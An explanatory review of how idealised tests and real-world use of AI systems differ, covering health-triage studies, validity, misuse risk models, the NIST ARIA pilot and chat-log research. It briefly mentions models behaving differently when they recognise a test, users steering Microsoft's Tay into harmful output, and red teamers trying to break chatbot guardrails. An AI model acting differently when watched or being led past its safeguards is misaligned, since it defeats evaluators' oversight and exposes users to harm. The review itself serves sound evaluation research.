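# Idealised and real-world evaluation of AI systems, and what each shows about misuse

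## What separates an idealised test from a real-world one, and what counts as misuse?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves, and what happens when people use it. In most evaluations, a developer or researcher controls the conditions by writing the tasks, picking the version of the system and scoring the results. A smaller body of work studies products already on the market, whose users have their own aims and, in a few cases, mean to do harm. The two kinds of evidence often disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, describes a gap between how systems perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards. One of its examples is a medical study in which models with strong test scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

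The gap between idealised and real-world tests is especially hard to close for misuse, because nobody can run a real attack as an experiment. Researchers rely instead on staged tasks that stand in for attacks, and on cases where companies catch people misusing their systems.

### One product, tested and used

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In February 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a staged test of how well it judges the urgency of a case. They wrote 60 short patient descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. Each answer had to be one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had set the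 correct letters beforehand. ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent letter than the physicians had in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%).

Those 64 responses came from four descriptions of just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such error in 128 responses on textbook emergencies such as stroke.

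OpenAI's spokesperson objected, telling Medical Economics, a trade magazine, that the company had designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions and that a single verdict on a single message did not reflect typical use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then tested the same cases on six other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-rated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might put them, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose a letter. Free-text answers therefore had the highest failure rate, the opposite of what one would expect from OpenAI's objection, but every "failure" among them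 recommended same-day care, which the researchers scored as C (within 24 to 48 hours) instead of D. In addition, 60% of the free-text answers told the patient to check or report something first, which a one-message test cannot follow up.

The field evidence comes from usage data and surveys. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions, according to OpenAI data reported by Medical Economics. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that some use chatbots to make their own diagnoses, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. This finding measures satisfaction, and someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about an asthma attack may well find the answer helpful that evening.

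The staged test has a right answer for every case but doesn't show how often such cases arise. The usage figures give a sense of scale, but almost no information about correctness. The product also changed after the test came out. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a general release to US users on 23 July, five months later.

### Five dimensions of a scale

In an idealised setting, the evaluator fixes the task, the user, the system version or the conditions of use. In a real-world setting, or field, people use a deployed product for their own aims, and researchers learn what they did from logs, investigation or fieldwork. Most studies fall somewhere between. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) arranges methods along a continuum from scripted benchmarks (fixed question sets with scored answers), through red teaming (staged attempts to make a system fail)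 and field tests, to long-term studies and incident tracking. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing as observing regular use under semi-controlled conditions, which puts it near the middle.

A single line hides a good deal, because a study can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. Five respects matter most.

In idealised tests, the user is often a script or a stranger working for a small fee. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how much people rely on AI advice and how much they should, found that 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. A third of the studies used no real AI and simulated its advice.

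The choice of task is also a matter of degree. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes tasks that arise in operation, tasks that researchers sample from realistic use, and tasks that researchers design. For a self-driving car, these would be driving on public roads, a representative set of journeys, and a test circuit.

The system tested can also differ from the one the public uses. Researchers usually access a model through its API, which lets software send it prompts directly, whereas the public uses a chatbot website that adds its own instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two with identical prompts and found that the websites scored systematically lower. Adjusting the API's settings did not reliably remove the difference.

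The user's stakes are harder to simulate. In *Of Course I Wouldn't Do That in Real Life*, Lew, Nguyen and colleagues (2011) discuss software that let people grey out unwanted files instead of deleting them. The software's designers tested it on participants' own computers. Lew and colleagues expect that people given folders of sample files would have deleted most of them and hardly used the new feature, because the files meant nothing to them.

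Finally, in an idealised test, someone is watching. People tend to behave differently when they know they are being watched, and some language models do so when they recognise a test, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. In real-world settings, the observer is usually the provider, whose staff can see what happens on their own service but little of what a user does next.

| Design | Who uses it | Who chooses the task | Version | Stakes for the user | Who observes |
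|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A script | Evaluator | Usually the API model | None | Evaluator |
| Red teaming | Recruited attackers | Attackers, within a brief | Test or live version | Pay, reputation | Developer or outside testers |
| Randomised trial with people | Recruited participants | Evaluator | Chosen for the trial | Usually pay | Researchers |
| Staged use of a live product | Researchers posing as users | Evaluator | Live product | None | Researchers |
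| Simulated deployment (a trial run on realistic conversations before release) | Nobody, or a simulated user | Past users or a simulator | Release candidate | None | Developer |
| Conversation logs | The public | User | Live product | The user's own needs | Provider or researchers, afterwards |
| Threat report (a provider's account of misuse it stopped) | People the provider caught | User | Live product | Gain, and the risk of a ban or arrest | Provider's investigators |

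The ChatGPT Health test belongs in the fourth row because it used a live product and invented patients. In the randomised trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 participants typed their own messages, but the researchers supplied the ten medical scenarios, so nobody was asking about their own illness. To find out which dimension matters, an evaluation can change only one of them. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes running the same scenarios both as scripted sessions and with panels of people, and scoring both with the same rubrics, so that most of the difference in scores should come from the people.

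### Two senses of misuse

Engineers gave the word "misuse" a specific meaning long before chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley, in their 1997 paper on people and automation, defined it as relying on automation too much, so that operators fail to monitor it or make biased decisions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a navigation system in this sense when they kept trusting it after it malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from use, which is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off, and from disuse, which is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Disuse commonly follows from false alarms. Their fourth term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform, rather than to anything hostile users do.

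Writers on AI risk usually use "misuse" to mean that a person causes harm with an AI system's help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse risks this way and gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting a "misuse attempt" only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

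These senses of misuse differ widely. A man with asthma who stays at home because a chatbot told him to has misused it in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. A fraudster who has a chatbot polish his letters and checks every line has not, because he relies on it sensibly. Using two terms is clearer. Malicious misuse is use intended to harm others or break the law. Unintended use has no harmful aim, but it falls outside what the system's makers built or tested it for, or it relies on the system more than is warranted.

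The line between intended and unintended use is not sharp, nor is the line between reasonable reliance and over-reliance. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Health as a feature to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". They also point out that health chatbots serve in practice as triage tools even when a disclaimer rules out diagnosis and treatment. Whether a frightened user who asks "do I need to go to hospital?" is outside the intended use depends on whether one treats the description or the disclaimer as authoritative. Whether the user relies on the answer too much depends on how often it is wrong, which is disputed.

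Whether a request is malicious misuse depends on the user's aim, which often isn't clear from the text. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about drug interactions. Staged tests avoid this problem because the testers assign the aim. Researchers studying logs have to infer it from the rest of the conversation or from other account data.

### Validity, realism and medicine's two words

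Researchers have standard terms for the ways a study can mislead. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies them to uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Internal validity is whether what a study varied caused the difference it found. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, places, systems and times.

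The ChatGPT Health test has strong internal validity because each description served as its own comparison. When a relative's reassurance was added, the share of borderline cases in which the advice shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, and the reassurance is the obvious cause. Internal validity is harder to achieve in longer studies. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, list threats that include the provider updating its model midway and control-group participants using an AI when they should work without one.

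The test's weak point is construct validity, because it measured a letter, given once, rather than the advice that a worried person would act on. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 25 times out of 25 in free text, but 4 times out of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it 25 times in free text and never when choosing a letter, while two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats. For some models, then, the format alone can produce the failure. The format probably does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's results, because its written explanations in the asthma case mentioned the warning sign, a raised carbon dioxide level, and then gave reasons to discount it.

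The two teams disagree about external validity. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard their test as lenient because its descriptions were complete, whereas real patients leave symptoms out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients also misreport, and that a chatbot can ask them questions. Neither team watched patients, so the question remains open. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the cautious view that a single study is evidence about one configuration of system, task and people, not about AI in general. That configuration includes time, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that readers mistake people's current performance with AI for their performance after some years of practice.

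Many papers discuss all this as "ecological validity", but they often leave the term undefined or use it in different senses. In *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, Pinson, Janowski and Gross examined 118 engineering papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. Of these, 37% never used it in the body, and another 31% did not define it. Among the rest, some used it to mean that the experiment resembled everyday life (what psychologists call mundane realism), and others to mean that the results generalise (external validity). A few kept to a meaning from the study of perception that dates back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in the 1940s: how closely the signal that reaches the senses tracks the object behind it.

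The confusion matters because a more realistic method does not guarantee a more valid result. Lew and colleagues, who themselves use "ecological validity" to mean realism, give the example of testing free shipping in real online shops, with real customers spending their own money, in the weeks before Christmas. The test would be highly realistic, but researchers could infer little from it about the effect of free shipping in March. Lew and colleagues also cite a study that compared tests of a mobile medical device in a working hospital and in a laboratory set up to resemble one. Researchers found more of the important usability problems in the laboratory.

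Medicine distinguishes between efficacy and effectiveness. Efficacy is how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, with selected patients and supervised doses. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary practice, where people have other illnesses and forget their pills. A benchmark score is closer to a finding of efficacy. The distinction also applies to safeguards, the refusals, filters, account checks and bans that providers use to prevent misuse, except that people trying to get around a safeguard can read about it online. Clymer and colleagues note that a safeguard may weaken after release as the pool of adversaries grows. They therefore want testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and well paid to succeed, so that the test errs on the side of caution.

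### From test results to added harm

To get from any of these measurements to harm, risk modellers do a subtraction. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do much the same but separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. A stripped-down version counts only successful attacks and leaves their size aside:

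*added successes per year = attempts × share that get useful help despite safeguards × success rate without AI × (uplift − 1)*

Uplift is a ratio in this formula, so an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Attempts without AI help succeed at the old rate, so they cancel out in the subtraction. Those with help succeed at the old rate times the uplift, and AI's contribution is the amount by which this exceeds the old rate.

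Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, a fifth of them get useful help from AI, 1% would succeed without it, and the uplift is 1.4. AI then adds 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.8 successes a year to the 10 that would have happened anyway. With ten times as many attempts and nothing else changed, it adds 8. An uplift of 1.4 can therefore be a small problem or a serious one, and the trial that measured it isn't enough to tell which.

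Each term is estimated from different evidence. Uplift comes from controlled trials, because only a comparison group shows what people would have managed on their own. That group also gives a success rate without AI, which can be checked against past incidents. Red teaming helps estimate the share that get help, but Clymer and colleagues treat this share as a curve. People get more harmful requests answered the more hours they spend evading safeguards, so the estimate also depends on how long real offenders persist. The number of attempts has to come from field records, which undercount. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, though the two figures differ in coverage as well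 as completeness.

Multiplying the terms also assumes they are independent, which is doubtful. People who are good at getting round safeguards may also be better than average at the crime. If the fifth who got help in the example had a 3% success rate without AI, the 0.8 would become 2.4.

A larger difficulty is that the formula takes the number of attempts as given, but AI may change it. Suppose AI draws people in, so that attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and suppose the newcomers are as able as those already trying, which is probably generous. Successes then rise from 10 a year to 108, an increase of 98, where the formula gives 8. Nearly all of the increase comes from people who would not otherwise have tried, most of whom got no useful help.

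Murray and colleagues' models of nine kinds of cyberattack tentatively support the same conclusion. No single factor dominated the added risk, and AI increased both the number and the quality of attacks. When nine security experts estimated the inputs for one of the models, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. Some of this difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. But a staged test cannot narrow the disagreement about the number of attempts, because its participants make an attempt when the researchers ask them to.

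## Does a system behave the same way with ordinary users as it does in tests?

The effect of safeguards in the formula may also depend on real use, as the number of attempts does. A model tested through its API handles each request without stored information about the user, whereas the released product may draw on a record of the user's job, illnesses and past questions. The few studies that test the same system in both settings each include only part of real use, such as people's own accounts or their own wording.

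### Real accounts, assigned questions

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, recruited 800 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Half used ChatGPT and half used Google's Gemini. Each person logged in to their own account, entered prompts the researchers had written, and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, where nothing carries over from one request to the next. They call the API tests offline evaluation and the tests with real accounts field evaluation.

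The study used only 13 prompts, because people had dropped out of longer surveys in pilot tests. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as restaurants, films, haircuts and companies. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral concepts.

When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time offline and 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Answers from users' accounts were more varied on all nine questions, by all three of the researchers' measures. Variety can be appropriate, since a restaurant recommendation should differ between Houston and Boston, but it is a problem when a question has one right answer. On one of the two medical questions from MMLU, the answers from users' accounts included all four options.

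To see whether personalisation could produce such differences, Wang and colleagues simulated three kinds of user through the API. For the first, they preceded the question with part of a past conversation chosen at random from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. For the second, they chose the past conversation most relevant to the question. For the third, they used a short description of the person asking. The descriptions produced more varied recommendations than real accounts did, while both kinds of history produced less varied ones. Descriptions can therefore exaggerate how much answers vary between real users, and even a simulation that matches this variation may not produce the same answers.

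The models also answered a much longer test, 514 MMLU questions, for the simulated users. Scores varied more between ten simulated users than between ten ordinary offline runs, whether the users had random histories or descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower for the simulated users than in any offline run. The variation was about as large as the 3.7-percentage-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, so a model's rank could depend on whose account it ran in.

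The study also found that, on 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave the users with random histories at least one answer that it had not given in ten offline runs. This figure is harder to interpret because some new answers would appear even without personalisation. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time will appear in one batch of ten runs and be missing from another about 24% of the time.

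The Tesla gap may come partly from the websites' own instructions and settings rather than from personalisation. The simulated users are cleaner evidence because only the text before the question changed. They show that a user's history can alter the answers, but not how much of the difference in the 800 accounts came from it. Running the same accounts with memory switched off would help separate the two causes.

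The benchmark result applies to a narrow set of questions, because Wang and colleagues deliberately picked ones that the models already answered inconsistently offline. A user's history would probably matter less on a question that a model gets right every time. Nobody in the study asked a question of their own, so the comparison also leaves out the variety in what people ask and how they phrase it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their field evaluation falls short of authentic use.

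Even so, their argument about repetition holds. *Real-World AI Evaluation* separates two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's output and what it calls "user entropy", the differences in how people phrase questions, adapt their work and interpret answers. If Y is the outcome and U is everything about the user that reaches the model, then by a standard identity in statistics:

*Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | U)] + Var(E[Y | U])*

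The first term on the right is the variation that remains when the same user repeats the same request. The second is the variation between users. A tester who repeats one API call a thousand times learns only about the first term, and only for one unusual user with no history.

This matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model never gives a certain harmful answer to users with no account history, but gives it in 10% of requests from accounts with a particular kind of history, and 1% of accounts have that history. If all accounts ask equally often, the harmful answer appears in 1,000 of every million requests, but no number of offline runs without account history will find it. The 13 prompts cannot show whether safeguards fail in this way, because none of them asked for anything dangerous.

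In at least one well-known case, users changed a system for the worse. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within hours it was producing explicit and harmful content. Wang and colleagues note that one can blame internet trolls or an evaluation that ignored how users would shape the system. Both explanations seem right, because the trolls were malicious and the feature that let users influence Tay gave them the means.

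### People who find their own words

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial, led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, in which participants worded their own questions. The medical scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Each participant had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other method. Most of the control group used a search engine.

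The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action a little over 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People who searched the web did better at naming the condition, identifying it more than 40% of the time. The uplift from using a chatbot instead of search, measured as the ratio of these two identification rates, was therefore below 0.9.

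Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that "the problem was interaction with people". That fits the diagnoses, where people using the models scored 60 percentage points lower than the models did alone. It fits the choice of action less well, because the models chose the wrong action more than two times in five even when given the whole scenario. If every participant had copied out the scenario and followed the advice, most of their wrong actions would probably have remained.

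For the diagnoses, one can picture the loss as a chain:

*share of people who are right ≈ share who tell the model enough × share of those to whom it names the condition × share of those who accept it*

If the middle term stays at 95%, the other two must multiply to about 37% for the final result to be 35%. People might tell the model enough 60% of the time and accept the right answer 61% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because some people would have known the condition anyway, and we can't work out the size of each loss from the final result alone.

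The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes problems at every step of participants' conversations with the model. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and Mahdi adds that people tend to share details gradually rather than all at once. Small differences in a question led to very different answers. The answers often mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell them apart, with some ignoring a correct diagnosis.

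Science News describes two participants who were given the same case, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is the textbook warning sign for this kind of bleeding, so the second message left out perhaps the most important fact in the case, one that a doctor would have asked about. Science News nevertheless presents the difference as a small change in description with an unexplained effect.

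The free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected suggest that newer chatbots may ask questions too. The Oxford trial used the leading models of late 2024, so its 35% is a poor estimate of what people would achieve with today's models. Its more durable finding is that a model's test score alone did not predict how well people would do with it, so a higher score on the same kind of test would not show how well they would do now.

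Someone with a real haemorrhage doesn't have to pick the important symptom out of a paragraph, as the participants did, but may be too frightened or too ill to type clearly. Real patients also return to the chatbot. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients used chatbots before seeing a doctor, to analyse their condition and compare treatments (three surgical options, in one case), and afterwards, to plan follow-ups and decide whether they needed to see the doctor again. Repeated use gives more chances for a doctor or a later question to correct a bad first answer, but also more time for that answer to cause harm. A trial that scores one decision per scenario measures neither effect.

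### Three kinds of test on the same applications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine the two settings in one design through its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in a November report (NIST, 2025). The applications were chatbots built for one or more of three harmless tasks, each standing in for a more serious risk.

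*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes test scenarios for chatbots. In "TV Spoilers", the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. The spoilers stood in for private data, trade secrets and dangerous information. According to the plan, a proxy like this removes the dangerous content but keeps the ways people try to get it. "Meal Planner" had to respect diets and allergies, as a proxy for systems that serve some groups of people worse than others. "Pathfinder" gave travel advice, and the risk was that it would confidently state something false, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

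Each application then went through three levels of testing. In model testing, an engineer ran scripted prompts to check that the application did what its makers claimed. The TV script had only three prompts, and the meal script had only eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people who had not been asked to break the rules used the application to find out about a series, plan a meal or plan a trip, for as long as they liked.

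Seven annotators read the 508 conversations and made 1,582 judgements about them. They mainly judged whether the application had violated a guardrail, either by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content, so a chatbot that refused to discuss the series at all would also fail. In the first set of judgements, annotators found a violation 185 times and none 445 times. They could not tell in 111 cases, and in another 223 they never reached the question because of their answer to an earlier one. A second set, which NIST labels "calibrated", has 49 violations and 218 non-violations. The violation rate among clear verdicts is 29% in the first set and 18% in the second, so the annotation procedure may matter a good deal. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter a violation, because both include conversations in which red teamers were trying to cause one.

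The testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

NIST then combined all this into a single risk score from 0 to 10. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation, which works upwards through a tree. For the travel application, the annotators' labels on field sessions came to 3.06 and the testers' own ratings to 1.67, giving a field score of 2.36. Scripted testing gave 0.72 and red teaming 2.88. The overall score is the highest of the three, so the travel application scored 2.88. The table shows this calculation for three of the seven applications, along with the scores for guardrail violations alone.

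| Application and measure | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel), all items | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B (TV), all items | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C (meals), all items | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |
| A, guardrail violations only | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 | – |
| B, guardrail violations only | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 | – |
| C, guardrail violations only | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 | – |

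Overall risk was highest in red teaming for the travel application, in field testing for TV and in scripted prompts for meals. The results differed partly because the levels of testing did not measure the same things. Nobody collected user ratings for the scripts, and annotators judged the human conversations on extra points such as padding, which scored about 7.4 in the field for all three applications.

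The guardrail item allows a fairer comparison because it appears at every level of testing. Red teaming produced higher scores on it than field testing for all three applications, as expected, and scripted prompts did so for the TV and meal applications. If such small samples can be trusted, the scripted prompts would have overstated how often ordinary users of those two applications encountered a violation.

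The meal application is a good reason not to trust scripted tests too far. Its overall score is the highest of three levels, so the 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted sessions, while both groups of human testers produced scores of about 3. Averaging the levels would have given 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators saw, that the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. There is some support for the third explanation, since one of the eight prompts asked for the hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

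Field testers of the TV application typically reported that the chatbot had revealed no spoilers (a risk score of 0.0), but annotators gave the field sessions 3.26 for guardrail violations. The chatbot may have violated its guardrails by withholding harmless information, which would fit the testers' complaints that its answers were unhelpful and incomplete. Or the testers may have read spoilers without recognising them, since someone who hasn't seen a series can't always tell which details give away the ending.

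Schwartz and colleagues describe the field tests as taking place in "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers had an assigned task, and the plan was to recruit them from volunteers in the federal government. They reported what they intended to do afterwards, but nobody checked whether they did it, for example by cooking the meal. The rules also barred applications from adapting to a user across sessions, which excluded the long-term personalisation that Wang and colleagues set out to study. The tests are even less realistic for malicious misuse, because developers have far stronger reasons to block dangerous information than plot twists. The rate at which testers obtained spoilers therefore can't be used to estimate how often people would get past safeguards against dangerous information.

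The pilot was a trial of the method, and NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other. The user ratings came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. The plan was to have thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for other organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

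### The same answer for different people

Whether advice is safe can also depend on who acts on it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe for Whom?* by keeping a chatbot's answer the same and changing what the evaluator knew about the user.

The researchers collected 2,700 posts from health and finance forums on Reddit and used language models to turn those that sought advice into general questions. The final set had six questions on each of eight themes, including debt and buying a home. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each with 14 personal details such as income. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems, such as heavy debt, chronic illness and little support from others.

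GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions but were given no information about the clients. Another OpenAI model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated the answers once for a generic user and again using a client's profile.

The answers scored about 5, or safe, when rated for a generic user. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for both health and financial advice and for all three models. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice hardly changed. For clients of low vulnerability, the answers scored between 5 and 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, slightly too strict.

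The chatbots behaved identically in every comparison, so the study measures what evaluations miss rather than a change in behaviour. It also depends heavily on o3, whose ratings Kempermann and colleagues did not validate against human experts. o3 might mark down almost any advice to someone when given a list of that person's troubles. The scores for low-vulnerability clients are some evidence against this, because knowing more about a person did not always lower the rating. But o3 may still exaggerate the danger to vulnerable people, and Kempermann and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

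Real users might mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. They drew the details from two lists, one of what professionals considered most relevant to safe advice and one of what regular chatbot users thought they would be most likely to disclose. The lists were very similar, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five details on health themes. With the added details, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating.

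Even that improvement may be optimistic, because it depends on people volunteering up to five relevant facts in their first message. Participants in the Oxford trial often didn't know what to tell the model, even with all the facts on a page in front of them. The users in *Safe for Whom?* only ranked what they thought they would disclose. A chatbot with a memory might already have some of the missing facts, such as the debt or the illness, but the study did not test one.

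## What do people actually try to do with AI systems?

In the Oxford trial and the NIST pilot, researchers chose the topic of each conversation. When people choose for themselves, they ask chatbots for recipes, essays, medical opinions and occasionally something the provider forbids. The best record of these choices is the conversation log, which contains the user's messages and the model's answers. Most users mean no harm, so logs are mainly evidence about ordinary and unintended use. Malicious misuse also appears in them, but so rarely that it is difficult to count.

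### Where the logs come from

One of two ways outside researchers can get whole conversations is to run a free chatbot and publish what people type. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two public web pages that required no account. Visitors had to agree to the release of their conversations before they could start. In just over a year, the pages collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. A later release runs to July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used its 37,845 Australian conversations.

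People who seek out such a page are unusual. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million conversations. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what the model could and would do. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, also showed a distinct group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

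The other way is to ask people for their own histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Each person exported their ChatGPT history, and a script on their own computer removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. This produced 202,590 conversations, some dating back to December 2022, from users who had given their age and gender. Two thirds of the participants were men, and all of them did online piecework. They were also all willing to share their history for money, which anyone with something to hide would presumably have declined to do.

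Providers hold every conversation on their own service, but privacy and volume keep their staff from reading more than a few. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues built, uses a model to answer set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost less than $50. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

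OpenAI's researchers fix the categories in advance. In a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a model sort messages into 24 types, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with the next, but they can be too broad for questions about safety. For example, questions about chest pain and shampoo both fall under "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care".

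### What most of the traffic is

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each. By the end of that period, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%) and writing (24%) together made up about 77% of use. Requests for tutoring or teaching accounted for 10% of messages and computer programming for 4.2%.

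In Clio's sample of a million Claude conversations, building web and mobile applications accounted for more than 10%. The Decoder reports that work made up 45% of Claude.ai use in Anthropic's second most recent figures, personal matters 42% and coursework 12%. Those figures came from a single week in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026).

A sample from a single week can't show how use changes with the calendar, and later that spring Anthropic began to sample conversations continuously. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m. An evaluator who took test questions only from weekday office hours would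 therefore get too few from the people most likely to be worried or alone.

OpenAI now publishes regular figures under the name Signals. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users and that creating and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages, still behind the three leading topics. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that, six months after signing up, new users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Someone given a chatbot for an hour in a trial is therefore likely to find a narrower range of uses than they would in six months.

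### Health, feelings and big decisions

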